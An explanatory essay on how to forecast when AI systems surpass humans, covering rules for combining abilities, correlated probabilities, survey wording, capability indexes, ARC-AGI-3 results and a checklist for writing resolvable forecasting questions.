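Forecasting when machines will surpass people, like judging whether they already have, requires a rule for combining results across abilities. Suppose machines pass the human median on knowledge in 2024, on raw capacity in 2025, on switching in 2027 and on social perception in 2031. Three forecasters who all predict this sequence could still give three different dates for when machines surpass people, because each could use a different rule.

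| Machines surpass people when they pass the median on | Date |
|---|---|
| any ability | 2024 |
| most abilities (three of the four) | 2027 |
| all abilities | 2031 |

The forecasters agree about everything the machines will do, yet their first and last dates are seven years apart.

The date when machines surpass people on average depends on how far ahead or behind they are on each ability. If machines stand at the 95th, 80th, 45th and 20th percentiles on four abilities in 2026, their average percentile is 60, so they surpass people on average before they surpass them on most of the abilities.

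### The chance that every ability has passed

Forecasters don't know when machines will surpass people at each ability, so they give probabilities. Suppose machines have a 50% chance of passing the human median on each of four abilities by a certain year. If the abilities progress independently, the chance that machines have passed the median on all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the chance that they have passed it on at least one is about 94%. If machines always pass the median on all four at the same time, both chances are 50%.

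| Passed by that year | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Moving together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 94% | 80% | 50% |
| At least three | 31% | 40% | 50% |
| All four | 6% | 20% | 50% |

The middle column assumes normal distributions. The number that have passed is equally likely to be zero, one, two, three or all four, by the same reasoning as in the comparison of Ann and Ben.

The correlation here describes the forecaster's uncertainty. It is high if learning that machines had mastered switching early would make the forecaster expect them to master social perception early too. That would be reasonable if both abilities depend mainly on computing power, but less so if social perception depends on better training with video. The strong general factor among language models suggests a positive correlation. But evidence for that factor comes mostly from text tests given to many models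 at about the same time, so it doesn't establish how the dates are related.

The median date for all four abilities to pass can be later than the latest of their four median dates, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose each ability is equally likely to pass at any time between the start of 2026 and the start of 2036, so that each has an even chance of passing by the start of 2031. If the abilities are independent, the chance that at least one has passed reaches 50% in August 2027, but the chance that all four have passed doesn't reach 50% until May 2034. For an even chance that all four have passed by a given date, each would need about an 84% chance of passing by then.

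### What surveys and forecasting questions ask

The best-known surveys of AI researchers show how much a question's wording affects their forecasts. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when machines would outperform human workers at lower cost. The combined forecast of those asked about every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while that of those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance only by 2116.

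These answers are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for tasks should be the later one. The researchers who forecast occupations may have answered differently because they first considered particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. The two wordings produced forecasts 69 years apart, while the forecast for tasks had moved by only 13 years since the previous survey, in 2022.

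More recent forecasts have tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. These results are a good reason to distrust long timelines for abilities that are already improving quickly. They are weaker evidence about when machines will surpass people in all abilities, which depends on the abilities that are improving slowly.

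Some forecasting questions avoid vague words such as "task" by naming tests. A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when a single AI system will meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who can send text, images and audio try to tell it from a person;
- assemble a complicated model car from instructions, when given suitable robotic hardware;
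- score at least 75% in every subject of a broad knowledge test, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The question requires a system to pass all four tests, and the knowledge test sets both a minimum score for each subject and a minimum average. A system that scored 99% in 56 subjects and 70% in the remaining one would average over 98% and still fail. The model car test matters even more, because a system that can't control a robot can't satisfy the question however well it thinks. The forecast date is therefore too late for someone interested only in mental abilities. The question also has no separate test of switching or of reading faces.

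Public predictions by company leaders rarely name tests. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research turns that description into something testable and is sceptical of the date. Elon Musk said in September 2026 that AI could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, as Mehta reports in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects general AI close to human level by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026).

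Differing definitions can't explain all of the disagreement between these forecasts. Musk's "all fields" is at least as strict as Hassabis's "close to the human level", yet Musk's date is earlier, so the two men must also disagree about the pace of progress. Anthropic's description uses an extremely demanding reference group but covers only "most disciplines", so a system could satisfy that part of the description and still misread a photograph of strangers.

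Forecasters can also predict several milestones separately instead of giving a single date. AI Futures, a forecasting group whose milestones Todd lists, separates the automation of coding from the automation of AI research, and both from AI that equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 and the best person 130, the AI must score 190. This definition requires a scale on which equal differences mean equal improvements, which percentiles don't provide.

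### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Forecasters often extend a trend in one number, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is a popular choice. The research group Epoch AI calculates the index from the results of more than 50 benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. Forecasters can therefore use the index to compare models that took different tests.

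GPT-6 Astra set a record of 169 at its launch in September 2026, up from 163, according to the newsletter Latent Space. In November, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 and reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so GPT-6 Astra's six-point gain equals about five months of progress at that rate.

Epoch AI set the scale for these scores by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so although they look like IQ scores, they aren't based on the distribution of human ability. The index can be used to compare models and to track how fast the best score is rising, but not to tell what percentage of people a model outscores. At 14 points a year, the best score would reach 188 in November 2027, but nobody has measured what that score would imply about a model's ability to read faces.

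Epoch AI could place people on the scale by having them take the same benchmarks, but a single number still wouldn't show their strengths and weaknesses across abilities. It already doesn't show how models differ in this way. Lee calculates separate indexes for math and software engineering in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
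|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra leads overall by two points and trails by three on software. Lee's overall figure for it is three points below its launch figure, so a two-point lead is too small to support a firm ranking. Missing results add to the uncertainty. At launch, Epoch AI had only one programming result for the model, from a medium reasoning setting, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

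Another index ranked the same models in the opposite order. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 on the firm's Intelligence Index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. The firm has also published figures in which Astra and Fable 5.1 tie. A forecast that "the best model will gain ten points" therefore means little unless it specifies the index and version.

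### Whether the slowest ability sets the date

Under the strictest rule, "all", the date depends entirely on the last ability in which machines surpass people, so forecasts under this rule are the most sensitive to surprises in that ability. In the invented case, the last ability is social perception, which machines pass in 2031. If developers concentrated on it and machines passed in 2028, the date for "all" would come three years earlier, and the dates for "any" and "most" wouldn't change.

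On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with its provider's harness used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This was a surprise, because ARC Prize had expected before the launch that people would stay more efficient, since a model that could solve a game might still need many more moves than a person. ARC Prize found that efficiency was closer to all or nothing, with leading models generally playing about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. A graph of the model's efficiency before that point would have done little to predict the change.

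In February 2026, François Chollet expected models to master ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year", and sooner if the large companies targeted it, according to a post quoted in a Hacker News discussion under a comment by intenex. After scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months, he said progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and, as Pixel Magazine reports, brought forward his forecast for AGI. He has announced ARC-AGI-4 for the first quarter of 2027.

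His original forecast of "about one year" was too slow if the provider's harness counts. With the standard harness, the best score in November was 81.2%, so models hadn't yet mastered the benchmark and the forecast could still turn out to be right.

Chollet's revision of his AGI forecast was reasonable, because models can evidently go from scoring almost zero on an ability to passing the human level within months. It is less clear how far this applies to other abilities. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but said nobody knows how robust its new skill is. He expects it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

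Social perception is a good test of this disagreement. Developers can train a model on millions of puzzle game attempts because a program can check whether each one succeeded, but no program can check whether a stranger in a video is embarrassed. Some social questions have factual answers, though, such as whether two people know each other, and developers could collect many of them. If training on these questions also improved how well models read emotions, models might catch up in social perception as suddenly as they did in puzzle games; otherwise, this last ability could lag for years.

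Opinions can change as quickly as scores. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A forecaster who changes a date this much should say whether the evidence concerns one ability or all of them. Better coding agents are direct evidence about coding but only indirect evidence about the last ability in which machines will surpass people.

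### Speed of learning as the target

A fixed list of abilities may be the wrong thing to forecast. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. This is intelligence that can learn to exceed people at anything important that they do, and can also fill gaps in what people can do.

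They sort definitions of AGI by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. Their own definition requires a system to be able to learn anything important. They argue that definitions based on performance lead to an ever-growing set of benchmarks, whereas definitions based on learning come with a natural measure, the speed of adapting to new tasks.

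Goldfeder and colleagues begin their case against AGI by claiming that human intelligence isn't general either. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, yet ordinary computers beat him easily, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and they don't notice the many tasks they can't do. Hassabis and Musk replied that they were confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

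The claim about the limits of real brains is probably right, but it matters more for what "general" means than for comparing machines with people. We can ask whether a machine outscores most adults on four abilities without assuming that those adults are good at everything.

Their proposal to measure learning is more useful, because it can change the forecast of when machines will surpass people. Suppose a machine already does 95 of 100 office tasks better than a typical employee, but needs 1,000 examples to learn a new one, while the employee needs ten. The machine is ahead in present performance but far behind in learning, which would matter to a company whose work changes every month.

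The speed of learning also needs a unit. If the machine gets through its 1,000 examples in an hour and the employee takes a day over ten, the machine learns faster measured in time but more slowly measured in examples. ARC-AGI-3 measures experience by counting moves, and GPT-6 Astra passed the human baseline on it, but that covers one kind of new task. The words "anything important" bring back the problem of choosing which tasks to list, because people disagree about which tasks are important, and "anything" is as strict as "all".

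### A checklist for questions that can be resolved

Even careful forecasters write questions that turn out to be ambiguous. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's January prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction seemed to have clearly failed after a run of AI-proved theorems, but a closer look made this less certain.

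The ambiguity remains even when judges are appointed to decide. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asked how the panel would decide. Judges without a written standard can also demand more as machines improve, as people did after computers won at chess.

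Published scores can also change. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports *Fortune*'s finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra after publishing it. The model's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and Claude Fable 5.1's listed score on a mathematics benchmark went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A forecasting question with an 80% threshold for that score could have resolved differently depending on when someone checked the post.

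The author of a question about machines surpassing people should therefore settle the following points before anyone makes a forecast.

1. **Abilities and tests.** Name one test for each ability, with its version. For social perception, specify video or photographs if written stories shouldn't count.
2. **People.** State who they are, how many there are and whether they all take every test. "A representative sample of 300 adults" is enough to work with, but "humans" is not.
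3. **Combining rule.** Write "above the median on each of the four tests" or "better than at least half of the sample on all four at once". The second is stricter, for the reasons that make dominance rare.
4. **Margin of error.** With 300 people, a system has to outscore about 56% of them before the 95% confidence interval lies wholly above the median.
5. **System and harness.** Require one system to take all the tests, and say which harness it may use. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, but TNW reports that it completed all the levels with one that Nvidia built.
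6. **Conditions and budget.** Fix the tools, the number of attempts and the most that a run may cost.
7. **Source and date.** Name the organisation whose figure counts and the day on which to read it, preferably a few weeks after publication.
8. **Missing results.** Say what happens if nobody runs the tests. Suppose a forecaster gives machines a 40% chance of being good enough by 2030, and independently gives a 50% chance that anyone tests them properly. If an untested system counts as a failure, the forecast should be 20%. If the question is cancelled instead, it should be 40%.
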